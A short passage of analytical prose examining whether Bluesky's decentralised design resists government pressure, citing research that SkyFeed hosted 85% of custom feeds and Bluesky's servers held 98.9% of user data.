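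They also argue that governments would find it harder to pressure many small services than a few large companies. This is the design's best answer to Samples and Matzko, but it assumes that the services are independent. Earlier research cited by Zhou and colleagues found that one tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85% of Bluesky's custom feeds in 2024, and that Bluesky's own servers held 98.9% of users' data. An official who wanted to suppress a feed would still have only a few companies to pressure.
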